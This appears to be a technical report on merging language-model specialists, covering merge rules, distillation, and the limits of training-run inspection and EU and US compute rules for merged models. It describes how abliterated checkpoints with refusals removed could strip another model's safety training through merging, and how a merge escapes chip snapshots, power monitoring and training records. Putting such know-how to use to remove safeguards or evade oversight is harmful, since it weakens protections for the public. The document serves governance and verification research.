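The columns of $U_0$ and $V_0$ are the matrix's main directions, and $\Sigma_0$ holds their strengths. ISO-merger leaves the strengths alone and combines the specialists' changes to the directions, $\Delta U_i$ and $\Delta V_i$:

$$U_\star = \text{polar}\Big(U_0 + \sum_i c_i \Delta U_i\Big), \quad V_\star = \text{polar}\Big(V_0 + \sum_i c_i \Delta V_i\Big), \quad W_\star = U_\star \Sigma_0 V_\star^\top$$

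Here "polar" means the nearest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and have length one. The coefficients $c_i$ prevent double counting. They keep each specialist's own weight change at full strength in the merge, at least to a first approximation. For two updates of equal length with cosine similarity $s$, that requires

$$c\,(1+s) = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{1}{1+s}$$

Orthogonal updates therefore get a coefficient of 1, as in a plain sum, while nearly identical ones get about ½, as in an average. Rebuilding a specialist with the base model's singular values missed a median of only 1.4% of its update. This is consistent with *The Path Not Taken*, which found that RL barely changes singular values.

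In the table below, τ³-Banking tests customer service at a bank, GDPval tests professional work, HLE consists of expert-level exam questions, IFBench tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and Terminal-Bench tests work on a command line. "Not guessing" comes from a test of factual knowledge and measures how often the model declines to answer when it can't do so correctly.

| Score | Before RL | Relevant specialist | Merged | Released, after SFT |
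|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| τ³-Banking | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| GDPval | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | – |
| HLE | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| IFBench | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | – |
| Not guessing | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 74.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 37.8 | – | 46.1 | 70.2 |

The merge kept most of the specialists' gains and sometimes exceeded them. It lost the most on τ³-Banking, about a third of the specialist's gain. Feng and colleagues' merged agents were also weakest at customer service. The higher score on BrowseComp is encouraging because its searches take many steps, and performance on long tasks had dropped sharply in several smaller merges.

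However, much of the released model's skill came from SFT after the merge, on 330 billion tokens of data generated mainly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. On Terminal-Bench, the specialists' RL and the merge together added 8.3 points, and the SFT added another 24.1. The team chose merging over distillation but did not report scores for a model distilled from the same five specialists.

### Distillation instead of merging

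Several other developers distilled their specialists into a single student model instead of merging them. *Motif 3* (2026) describes distilling seven specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve into a 250-billion-parameter model. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 was distilled from more than ten teachers.

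Xiaomi's experiments suggest that a poor choice of merging rule could lose most of the benefit of RL. Ma and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 is the SFT model and 1 is the specialist in each domain. Uniform averaging scored only 0.33, compared with 0.86 for task arithmetic and 0.94 for distillation. They also distilled specialists into the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, close to the specialist's 74.2%.

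Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage in a controlled comparison, *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*. They trained specialists in maths, science, coding, instruction following and agentic tool use from two Qwen3 models, and merged them by task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.6. They compared the result with distillation from the same specialists and with joint RL on the pooled data.

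| Score | Base | Relevant specialist | Merge | Joint RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v3, 4B | 63.9 | 72.2 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| BFCL v3, 8B | 58.6 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 62.2 |
| IFBench, 4B | 30.3 | 49.0 | 41.0 | 39.8 | 47.3 |
| IFBench, 8B | 25.9 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 42.8 |
| Average of eight tests, 4B | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| Average of eight tests, 8B | 42.0 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.6 | 53.2 |

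Merging did slightly better than distillation on average and kept most of the improvement in function calling. Its weakness was instruction following, where it kept only about 60% of the gain on IFBench. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of reinforcement from the other specialists. Maths, science and coding reinforced one another, which made up for multiplying each update by 0.6. The share of the instruction-following gain that survived is close to that coefficient.

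A developer who needs to keep every specialist's skill therefore has good reason to distil, even if the average score does not improve. The extra compute is moderate. Training the five 4B specialists took 5,220 GPU-hours and distillation added 741, while merging took minutes. Joint RL needed no specialists and took 3,042 GPU-hours in total.

These tests involve fairly short tasks. Distillation takes more compute on long tasks because the student has to generate new trajectories throughout training. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) therefore trains the student on trajectories that the specialists have already produced.

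Some training pipelines also combine merging with distillation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) starts distillation from a merged model, whose predictions are already closer to the teachers'. The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, also went through a merge and then distillation. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes alternating between training and merging, followed by a final merge that combines distilled checkpoints with the specialists.

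### Merging checkpoints from a hub

Anyone can download fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and combine them with mergekit, an open-source toolkit from Arcee that implements the standard merging rules. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used mergekit to test what happens when the checkpoints have little in common. The study chose 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four models, two Llama and two Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It merged random sets of 2 to 10 checkpoints, as well as all 12, and averaged the accuracy over 16 general benchmarks.

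| Merging rule | Change with 2 models, points | With 6 | With 12 | Merges of 6 that beat the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 | 100% |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 | 87% |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 | 82% |
| Task arithmetic + Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 | 63% |
| TIES + Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 | 97% |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 | 8% |
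| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 | 12% |

Task arithmetic, the oldest rule, was the only one to give a reliable improvement of any size, and even that was about one point. Model Stock moves only part of the way from the base towards the average of the checkpoints, and it barely changed the scores. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which rework the main directions of the task vectors, made the models worse. Iso-C sets the strengths of all the combined vector's directions to their mean, so it amplifies weak directions that may be mostly noise. Both rules moved the weights much further from the base than task arithmetic did. (Iso-C is a different method from K2-Horizon's ISO-merger, which preserves the base model's strengths.)

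When Hitit and colleagues used TIES, they kept the largest 10% of each task vector and multiplied the merged result by 0.1. They chose these settings because TIES was sensitive to the size of the updates. With these settings, the merged model could hardly differ from the base, so TIES had little chance to help or harm.

They also conclude that task arithmetic usually beats the best single checkpoint, but their figures undermine this. For Qwen3-4B, 9 of the 12 checkpoints score higher than the one labeled best. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with the base model.

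One reason these merges gain so little, when specialists trained for a paper often combine well, is that only a quarter of the checkpoints beat their own base model on these tests. On average, the checkpoints scored 1.1 points below their base models. Research papers usually test a merge on the skills that the models being merged were trained for, whereas these tests measured general knowledge and reasoning, even for merges of checkpoints trained to speak Italian or judge business pitches.

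The checkpoints also had conflicting aims. The Llama 3.2 3B models included a safety specialist from *MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark for merging, and an "abliterated" model, whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse requests. In a separate test, Hitit and colleagues merged only maths and medical specialists. The joint merge did almost as well in each field as a merge of that field's specialists alone, so public checkpoints can combine well if their roles are distinct. *Behavior Knowledge Merge* and BACAM also used public agents, but ones chosen for clearly different tasks.

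*Branch and Consolidate* cites the study when it describes merging's gains on large language models as less reliable. That description is fair for a random collection of checkpoints, but the study offers little evidence about specialists that one developer trained from the same starting point.

The study also does not test agentic skill. Its checkpoints include TxAgent, a medical agent that uses tools, and a model for controlling smart-home devices, but none of the 16 benchmarks requires a tool call. Average accuracy is a poor substitute, because function-calling scores can fall further than others, as Cao and colleagues found. A user who merges in a function-calling checkpoint therefore has to test function calling directly.

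### Combining adapters

LoRA adapters are cheap to share, but there are two ways to add their thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and they give different results. Adding the matrices separately produces

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two terms mix one adapter's $B$ with the other's $A$, and neither training run produced them. Their size is also arbitrary. Doubling $B_1$ and halving $A_1$ leaves the first adapter's effect unchanged but alters both mixed terms. Multiplying out each product first avoids the problem. Placing the matrices side by side does too, and keeps the result in adapter form:

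$$\begin{pmatrix} B_1 & B_2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} A_1 \\ A_2 \end{pmatrix} = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

The price is a larger adapter, since two of rank 16 become one of rank 32.

Wu and colleagues also trained every specialist as an adapter, and the adapters did about as well as fully trained models on their own tasks. The merged adapters averaged 62.7 for the 4B model and 52.8 for the 8B model, about a point below the merges of fully trained specialists. On BFCL, which tests function calling, the 4B merge kept only 56% of the function-calling adapter's gain, while the 8B merge did slightly better than the adapter alone. A user can also keep the adapters separate and switch between them, which worked better than merging in Shi and colleagues' experiments with research agents.

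### Does safety training survive a merge?

Whether a merged model still refuses harmful requests depends partly on when the safety training took place. If all the specialists start from a model that already refuses, averaging keeps that training at full strength because it is in their shared starting weights, though the specialists' own updates can still weaken it. If only one donor had safety training, averaging also shrinks the update that taught it to refuse. For example, halving the coefficient of Huang and colleagues' chat vector made one model's answers far less safe.

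Meituan evidently considered this a risk. The general RL after its merge was meant partly to "prevent any regression of core competencies like safety after fusion", according to *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking*. The finished model scored 93.7% on Meituan's private tests of harmful content and 97.1% on those about crime, higher than any of the six other models compared. Because the model was tested after the extra RL, these scores show that a merged model can be made safe, but not how much safety training survived the merge.

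The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another approach. Its developers trained one specialist for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation, then distilled both into one student model. The type of task determines which specialist supervises the student. The student may therefore learn little from the safety specialist on agentic tasks, so it could refuse a harmful question in conversation but still carry out a similar request with tools.

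*K2-Horizon* offers more direct evidence about a related habit, declining to guess. RL had rewarded one specialist for admitting ignorance, and the merged model declined to guess more often than that specialist did (34.9% of the time compared with 20.8%). Such a habit can therefore survive a merge with four other specialists. But declining to guess is different from refusing to help with a crime, and no one was trying to remove the habit.

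Merging models from a hub carries a more obvious safety risk. The task vector of an abliterated model contains the change that removed its refusals, and adding that vector to another model with the same base may remove that model's refusals too. Hitit and colleagues included abliterated models for both Llama bases but did not test refusals, so their study would not have shown whether a merge that gained a point of accuracy had also become much less safe.

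### Do small-model results apply to large ones?

Most controlled experiments on merging use models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in which every parameter is active for every token. In a large mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only some blocks of parameters. If the router scores two blocks at 0.51 and 0.49 and can pick only one, a tiny change to the router's weights can send the token to the other block. Merging could therefore cause sudden changes in behaviour that the smaller models would not show.

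K2-Horizon's results suggest that this is manageable when the specialists stay close together. In its attention and shared blocks, RL had rotated the main directions by a median of only 1.6 to 3.8 degrees, depending on the specialist. The results also resemble what Wu and colleagues found at 4 and 8 billion parameters, with most gains surviving and one skill losing about a third. However, this is a single merge, and the team did not report results for plain task arithmetic or averaging on the same specialists.

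There is less evidence at this scale for merges by outsiders. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes R1T-Chimera, which combines two 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, as the first merge to improve a very large model. Both parents came from the same developer and the same base. Hitit and colleagues tested varied checkpoints only up to 8 billion parameters, and SFT checkpoints usually lie much further from their base than K2-Horizon's specialists did. Success with closely related RL specialists is therefore a poor guide to how well merging a dozen unrelated versions of a large model would work.

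## What can inspection of training runs show about a merged model?

If a treaty or law let developers build AI tools but not autonomous agents, inspectors could enforce it by checking how developers train their models. They would read the declared recipe, sample the logs and data, and compare the reported compute with what the chips did. RL on multi-step tool use would break the rule. Inspectors would also have to look for SFT on agent trajectories, since Wang and colleagues' coding agent learned its skill that way.

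Merging complicates this plan because the last step in making an agent can be an addition, which no training log records. The tool-use experiment by Tang and colleagues is a good test case. It involved five sets of weights:

| Weights | How they arose | What the training records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba's own training | Only Alibaba knows |
| Movies model after SFT | SFT on API documentation and opening steps of trajectories | No RL |
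| Movies model after RL | RL on tool-use tasks with simulated APIs | Agentic RL, with a reward for successful calls |
| Target model after SFT | The same kind of SFT for another category of tools | No RL |
| Final model | Target model + (Movies after RL − Movies after SFT) | There was no training run |

An inspector who looked only at the target model's training run would find SFT on data that includes tool-use trajectories. Those trajectories would justify further questions, but the inspector would not see the RL that the final model benefits from, because it took place in a separate run on different tools.

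The donor's records can be incomplete in the same way. Tang and colleagues extracted a vector in five rounds, so the log of the last round would cover only about a fifth of the RL steps.

### Matching training runs to chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and detailed system for checking rules on large training runs:

1. At random times, software built into each AI chip copies the part of the network's weights that the chip is holding. It stores a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for inspectors to read later.
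2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with its settings, its data in order, and intermediate checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that explains each stored hash.
4. On a computer cluster that both sides trust, they rerun parts of the transcript to confirm it, then check it against the rules.

A register of chip owners would prevent developers from using chips that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors could read properties from a transcript such as the fraction of training steps that used RL, which is close to what a ban on agentic RL would require.

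The number of chips to inspect in each period of $T_m$ days is

$$s \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\,(1-e^{-fT_m})\right)}\cdot\frac{T_m}{T}$$

where $p$ is the desired chance of catching a forbidden run, $H$ is the amount of computation that makes a run count as large, $a$ is what one chip can do in a day, $C$ is the number of chips the developer owns, $T$ is the length of the run in days, and $f$ is the number of snapshots per chip per day. The fraction $H/(aTC)$ is the smallest share of the chips that the run could occupy.

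Shavit calculates that a company with 1,000 H100 chips would need 243 inspections a year for a 90% chance of detecting a training run the size of GPT-3's. Many agentic RL runs are far smaller. Wu and colleagues trained five 4-billion-parameter specialists in a total of 5,220 GPU-hours. If those were H100-hours, the same chance of detecting a run as large as all five combined would require about 4,100 inspections a year, or about four per chip. Shavit's system is meant for the largest runs and explicitly excludes small-scale training, including small-scale fine-tuning of existing models.

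Rerunning a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit builds on proof of learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, $W_i$ and $W_{i+k}$, repeats the $k$ training steps between them to get $W'_{i+k}$, and checks that

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k}\rVert_2 < \epsilon$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for small differences between hardware runs. Researchers later found ways to fake such proofs. Shavit needs a stronger version, because the developer knows the real transcript and may be willing to spend more compute on a fake than on the original run. No one had a provably secure method when Shavit wrote. Having developers commit to their data before training would help, but it is unclear how to do this for RL, where the model generates much of its data during training.

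If a developer adds a task vector between two checkpoints and the inspector reruns that segment, the result will differ from the recorded checkpoint by roughly the added vector. Whether the test fails depends on the vector's length and on $\epsilon$. If the developer adds the vector after the last training step, the transcript is accurate and complete, but its final weights differ from the released model's. Inspectors would notice the addition only if they compared the two sets of weights.

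Two other parts of Shavit's design would help. Chips could also take snapshots while running a finished model, so a merged model in use would leave a hash that can't be traced to any transcript. Shavit also suggests starting every run from random weights generated from a known seed. A run that starts from merged weights would fail that check, and both Meituan and the K2-Horizon team continued training after merging. However, ordinary fine-tuning would fail it too, so a practical rule would have to accept other starting points if the developer can trace them to earlier runs, of which a merged model would have several.

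### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent schemes collect different evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that issue signed certificates of how much computing they did, which stage of a model's life it was for, or what data and model it involved. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that also enforce rules, for example by blocking further training until the model has been evaluated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines a register of workloads with partial reruns. It also proposes small groups of chips whose outside connections are too slow to share gradients in a large training run.

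*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes software that signs a record linking a training job's data and settings to the resulting model. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images.

All of these measures focus mainly on training jobs or large workloads, and a plain merge is neither. It uses no gradients, so slow connections don't prevent it, and a chip that blocks further training doesn't block adding weights together. Signed records are more useful because they would show that no recorded job produced the released model.

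Power use is another source of evidence. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published false-positive rates for detecting training from power data. In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported some from simulations. Training repeats a similar computation at every step, so its power draw has a rhythm. The paper's method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective of eight ways to hide a run avoided detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs when given a full day of data. Merging by adding a task vector involves no repeated steps, so it produces no rhythm to detect. The method could detect the donor's training, though RL may be harder to recognise because the model spends much of the time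 generating attempts.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suits merging better because its framework covers the models and code a company deploys as well as those it develops. The paper notes that a rule covering only development would need fewer checks. For merged models, that could remove the checks on deployed models that would reveal the missing merge step.

| Evidence | Donor's RL run | The addition | The merged model in use |
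|---|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots and transcripts | Visible if large and on monitored chips | Visible only inside a rerun segment | A hash with no matching transcript |
| Signed compute certificates | Chip time and stage of training | Minutes of chip time at most | Ordinary use |
| Signed training records | Data, settings and output | No record | Matches no recorded output |
| Power use | A rhythm, if the run is long enough | No rhythm | Ordinary use |

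### How much compute does a merge take?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a convenient way to compare merging with training. Training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is approximately

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $L$ the time in seconds, $H$ the peak speed of a chip and $U$ the share of that speed in actual use. For a large language model, $C \approx 6PD$ also works, with $P$ parameters and $D$ training tokens.

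Tang and colleagues ran 100 steps of RL on one long document in 91 minutes on eight A100 chips. This comes to about $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, assuming a peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip and 50% utilization, as in one of the Commission's worked examples. Computing and applying Tang and colleagues' skill vector takes one subtraction and one addition for each of the model's 7.6 billion parameters.

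| Operation | FLOP, approximately |
|---|---|
| Pretraining Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²³ |
| 100 steps of RL on one document | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Extracting and adding a skill vector | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |

The RL took about 400 million times as much compute as the merge. The task was question answering, and the ratio would probably be larger for RL with tools, because agents generate long trajectories. Merges that process data take more compute, though M2A's merge still took far less than the SFT that produced its agent. Learned merges such as BACAM use gradient steps, so they produce training logs.

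A plain merge uses so little compute that any threshold low enough to catch it would also catch nearly everything else people do with computers. It is more useful to ask whether the donor's compute counts towards the merged model's total.

### Who holds the donor's records?

| | Developer trained the donor | Someone else published the donor | Third party merges after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Donor's and recipient's | Donor's and recipient's | Donor's and recipient's, but none by the third party |
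| Who has the records | The developer | The developer has the recipient's, the publisher has the donor's | The original developers |
| What inspectors could request | All runs, checkpoints and merging coefficients | The donor's name, version and hash, then the publisher's records | A list of checkpoints and settings from the third party |

Inspection works best when the developer trained the donor itself, as ByteDance, Meituan and Tang and colleagues did. Both runs took place on chips the developer owned or rented. Inspectors have to ask for every training run, including those that seem to belong to other models.

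Once an inspector has the checkpoints, confirming the merge is much easier than confirming the training, because repeating the addition gives the same result apart from rounding, while a repeated training run drifts due to hardware noise. To confirm the merge in Tang and colleagues' model, the inspector needs three checkpoints and a coefficient of 1. A rule with random steps, such as DARE, also requires the random seed, and a learned merge requires its own transcript.

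If someone else published the donor, an inspector can still repeat the addition because the donor's weights are public. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* combined three published agents, each trained by another team. The RL logs and data belong to those teams, who may work in another country or may not have kept them. A published paper or a test of the donor may be enough to show that it is an agent, but neither lets an inspector confirm which data and rewards were used to train it.

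When a third party merges two released models, the developer of the recipient model may have followed every rule, and its records contain no sign of the merge because it wasn't involved. Shavit's system doesn't cover this case. It doesn't address the spread of copied weights, and Shavit considers monitoring personal computers ethically unacceptable.

Inspectors could instead test, before release, how easily others could turn a model into an agent. Shavit's list of properties to check already includes benchmark scores after fine-tuning. Adding public agent vectors from the same base to the model's weights would be a similar test that takes much less compute, but it could not cover vectors published later.

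### How the law treats merged models

EU law comes closest to addressing merging. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, a general-purpose model is presumed under the EU's AI Act to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. When a developer merges its own models, the Commission regards the result as a later stage of the same model, so the model's documentation and any risk assessment must also cover the merge.

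The guidelines also state that when a developer combines weights, the compute used to train those weights counts towards the merged model's cumulative total. They do not explain how to count a shared base. Suppose pretraining the base took $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and training each of two specialists from it took another $10^{23}$. Counting the base once gives $6.2 \times 10^{24}$, well below the systemic-risk threshold. Adding the two models' full totals gives $1.22 \times 10^{25}$, which is above it. Counting the base once seems more sensible, because the developer used that compute only once.

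Someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP for others.

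For a merge, the answer depends on what counts as compute "used for the modification":

- Counting only the additions, no plain merge would come anywhere near a third.
- Counting the donor's fine-tuning as well, hardly any would. For Qwen2.5-7B, the limit would be about $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 40,000 times the 100 steps of RL above.
- Counting all the donor's training, including the shared base, nearly every merge of two complete models would exceed a third.

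The guidelines do not specify which of these readings applies. They justify the threshold on the grounds that modifications typically involve training on more data, which merging does not. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the European Commission could still decide that a merge had significantly changed a model's capabilities. Its *General FAQ* is less flexible, describing modifiers as providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third limit. Neither text is legally binding.

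This gap is not unique to merging. The Commission set the limit high enough to exclude most fine-tuning, so a third party who trained the same skill into the model by RL would usually fall below it too. The guidelines may have changed since 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the original. That date could reflect a revision or a misprint.

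In the United States, the main state laws apply only to much larger models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces a law on foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, RL or "other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. A merge could be a material modification, but merging takes negligible computation, and the law does not address whether the computation used to train a donor model counts toward the total.

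A third party who merges two such models probably falls outside SB 53. The law applies to a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. A company that already qualifies has to publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" frontier model. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial, and the report does not have to cover parent models or training methods.

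The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is nearly identical. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect in January 2027. The original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model, which was the closest either state came to a rule about parent models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final version dropped that clause.

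Distillation and merging can produce similar models, but EU law counts their training compute differently. The compute used to train Wu and colleagues' five specialists would count towards the cumulative total if a developer merged them, but not if the developer distilled them into one model. Compute used to generate private training data for the distilled model would still count. A developer close to a threshold therefore has a legal reason to prefer distillation.

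California will review its definitions every year, starting by January 2027. One criterion is whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, so the treatment of donor models could come up in these reviews.

### Would declaring parent checkpoints close the gap?

The main argument for inspecting training runs still applies to merged models. Merging can move a skill from one model to another, but some training run had to produce the skill first. If developers had to declare every checkpoint that contributed to a model, inspectors could trace each one to its training run and apply the same checks there.

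The EU already has a limited version of this duty. IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*, a copy of the form in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, has a field for "model dependencies". A provider whose model is a modification of one or more general-purpose models already on the market has to name them there. The European Commission (2025) included a similar field in its template for public summaries of training data. "One or more" leaves room for merges, but several kinds of donor escape:

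- A specialist that never left the company was not on the market. Tang and colleagues' Movies model would be an example if a company had made it.
- A merge by someone who does not legally count as a provider requires no form at all.
- An open-source donor without systemic risk may have no detailed training documentation, because the AI Act exempts its provider from preparing any for regulators.

A stronger duty to declare would cover internal checkpoints, the formula and coefficients of each merge, and the starting weights of every run. The declaration for Tang and colleagues' final model would fit on one line, and an inspector could use it to go directly to the RL run on Movies.

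Inspectors could also partly check such a declaration by applying the declared formula to the declared checkpoints. If the result does not match the released weights, something is missing or wrong. This is a major advantage over a declared training recipe, which inspectors can confirm only through expensive and imperfect reruns. This comparison with the released weights works for plain merges. If the developer trained the model further after merging, the formula should reproduce the weights at the start of that training, and inspectors need the transcript to check the rest.

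Even a complete declaration of a merged model's parents may not lead to useful training records. The donor's run may have been too small for any monitoring system to detect, or may have predated the rules. It may also have used no RL. Chung and colleagues restored a theorem prover's function calling with SFT on only 100 traces, and a search for large RL runs would miss that kind of donor. If a developer omits a parent and withholds the checkpoints needed to repeat the merge, inspectors have to look for evidence in the finished weights.

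### Testing the finished model

Regulators could instead test what a model can do, regardless of how it was made. A model that completes long tasks with tools is an agent whether it gained the skill through RL, SFT or adding a task vector. Testing also works in all three cases above if the tester can get access to the model, and it doesn't require cooperation from the donor's developer.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes evaluations at regular intervals during training, but these would miss a merge made after training. It would be better to test a model in use whenever its weights change. Since a developer can make a new merge in minutes, full tests of every version would be slow and expensive. A report by the EU's Joint Research Centre discusses measuring how much a model's behaviour changes after a modification, to help decide whether it is legally a new model. A quick measurement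 of this kind could determine which merges need a full evaluation.

A model that completes the tasks in such tests clearly has the skill, but if it fails, the skill may still be easy to bring out, as it was in Chung and colleagues' prover. Testers therefore need to try some fine-tuning and merging themselves, and to include long tasks as well as single function calls.

Testing can show that a model is an agent, but not that its developer broke a rule against agentic training, since the skill could have come from a donor model that someone else trained. Testing is therefore the more direct way to enforce a law that limits what models can do, but inspectors still need the training records of every parent model to enforce one that limits how developers train them.

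## Can a merge be recognised from the finished weights?

If a developer does not declare one of a merged model's parents, an inspector may still be able to detect it from the released weights. How much the inspector can learn depends mostly on having the right models to compare the weights with.

### Solving for the coefficients

The easiest case is a linear merge whose base and possible donors are all public. Subtracting the base from the merged model leaves a vector $m$, which should be a weighted sum of the donors' task vectors:

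$$m = \theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_{\text{base}} \approx \alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2$$

Only the two coefficients are unknown, and a 7-billion-parameter model gives 7 billion equations. Least squares finds the coefficients that minimise the total squared error.

Suppose both task vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.08, about what McClendon measured between two AppWorld specialists, and the developer added half of each. Projecting $m$ onto the first vector gives

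$$\langle m, \tau_1\rangle = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.08 = 0.54$$

This is slightly too high, because the second vector points partly in the same direction. Least squares corrects for the overlap by solving the equations for both projections together:

$$\alpha_1 + 0.08\,\alpha_2 = 0.54, \qquad 0.08\,\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 0.54$$

The solution is exactly 0.5 for each donor.

Near-orthogonal task vectors make the merge coefficients easy to estimate and the estimates stable. If two vectors have cosine similarity $s$, their overlap multiplies the variance of each estimated coefficient by $1/(1-s^2)$. This adds less than 1% to the variance at $s = 0.08$, but multiplies it by about 50 at $s = 0.99$, where a little noise can cause one donor's contribution to be attributed to the other. The full weights of two models with the same base are at least that similar, so the base weights must be subtracted before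 estimating the coefficients.

### Reading the recipe of a published merge

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) tests whether merges can be recognised in models from Hugging Face whose makers had published their merging recipes. The tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 GB. It samples the same positions in every model, so a linear merge of the weights is also a linear merge of the samples.

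| Model | Published recipe | Recovered from the samples |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | SLERP of two donors, with a mix that varies by layer | Layer-by-layer mix, correlation 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the other main blocks |
| Monarch-7B | DARE and TIES, weights 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descended from Monarch-7B alone | 1.000 for Monarch-7B, about 0 for two decoys |

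Recovering the coefficients was easier than proving that a merge took place, because adding a second donor to the fit always reduces the error a little, even if that donor had nothing to do with the model. The tool therefore measures what fraction of the best single parent's error disappears when it allows a mixture. An exact merge scores near 1, a merge followed by fine-tuning about 0.4, and an ordinary fine-tuned model that shares the base about 0.25. Bin Adil and Aamir set the threshold for calling a model a merge at 0.30.

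NeuralPipe scored 0.78, but Monarch scored 0.22, so the tool classified Monarch as ambiguous even though the estimated coefficients were accurate to within 0.011. DARE's random dropping had left noise about as large as the task vectors. Two of Monarch's three donors were also nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.987 between their task vectors.

The tool can also scan a model against a reference database without a list of suspects. In the main test, it picked the correct parent for all 13 models and made no false matches in 107 wrong pairings, although the true error rate could still be nearly 3%. The scan is much less useful for merges because it reports a likely merge only when a model matches two different families. Models from different families rarely combine well, so the scan will miss most merges that work. To detect those, an inspector has to name the possible donors and run the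 fit.

### What weakens the fit

A missing donor is the most serious problem. When Bin Adil and Aamir left Monarch off the list of candidates for AlphaMonarch, the fit gave a coefficient of 0.44 to one of its grandparents. If the missing donor's vector is nearly orthogonal to the others, the known coefficients stay about right and the rest goes into the leftover error, but further fine-tuning would also leave an error there.

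If a company built a model like Tang and colleagues' tool-use model but never released the two Movies models used to compute its skill vector, an outsider could still subtract the public base model's weights and find a large change. But a single ordinary training run could explain that change just as well.

Non-linear rules distort the coefficients. In the earlier four-parameter example, TIES without trimming gave (0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.6). Fitting that result to the two donors gives 0.76 for A and 1.09 for B, although the rule treated them alike. Bin Adil and Aamir expect TIES to add error without biasing the weights, but they tested this only on two donors too similar to have many sign conflicts. An inspector who suspects TIES can instead run it on the candidates with a range of settings and compare the results with the released model.

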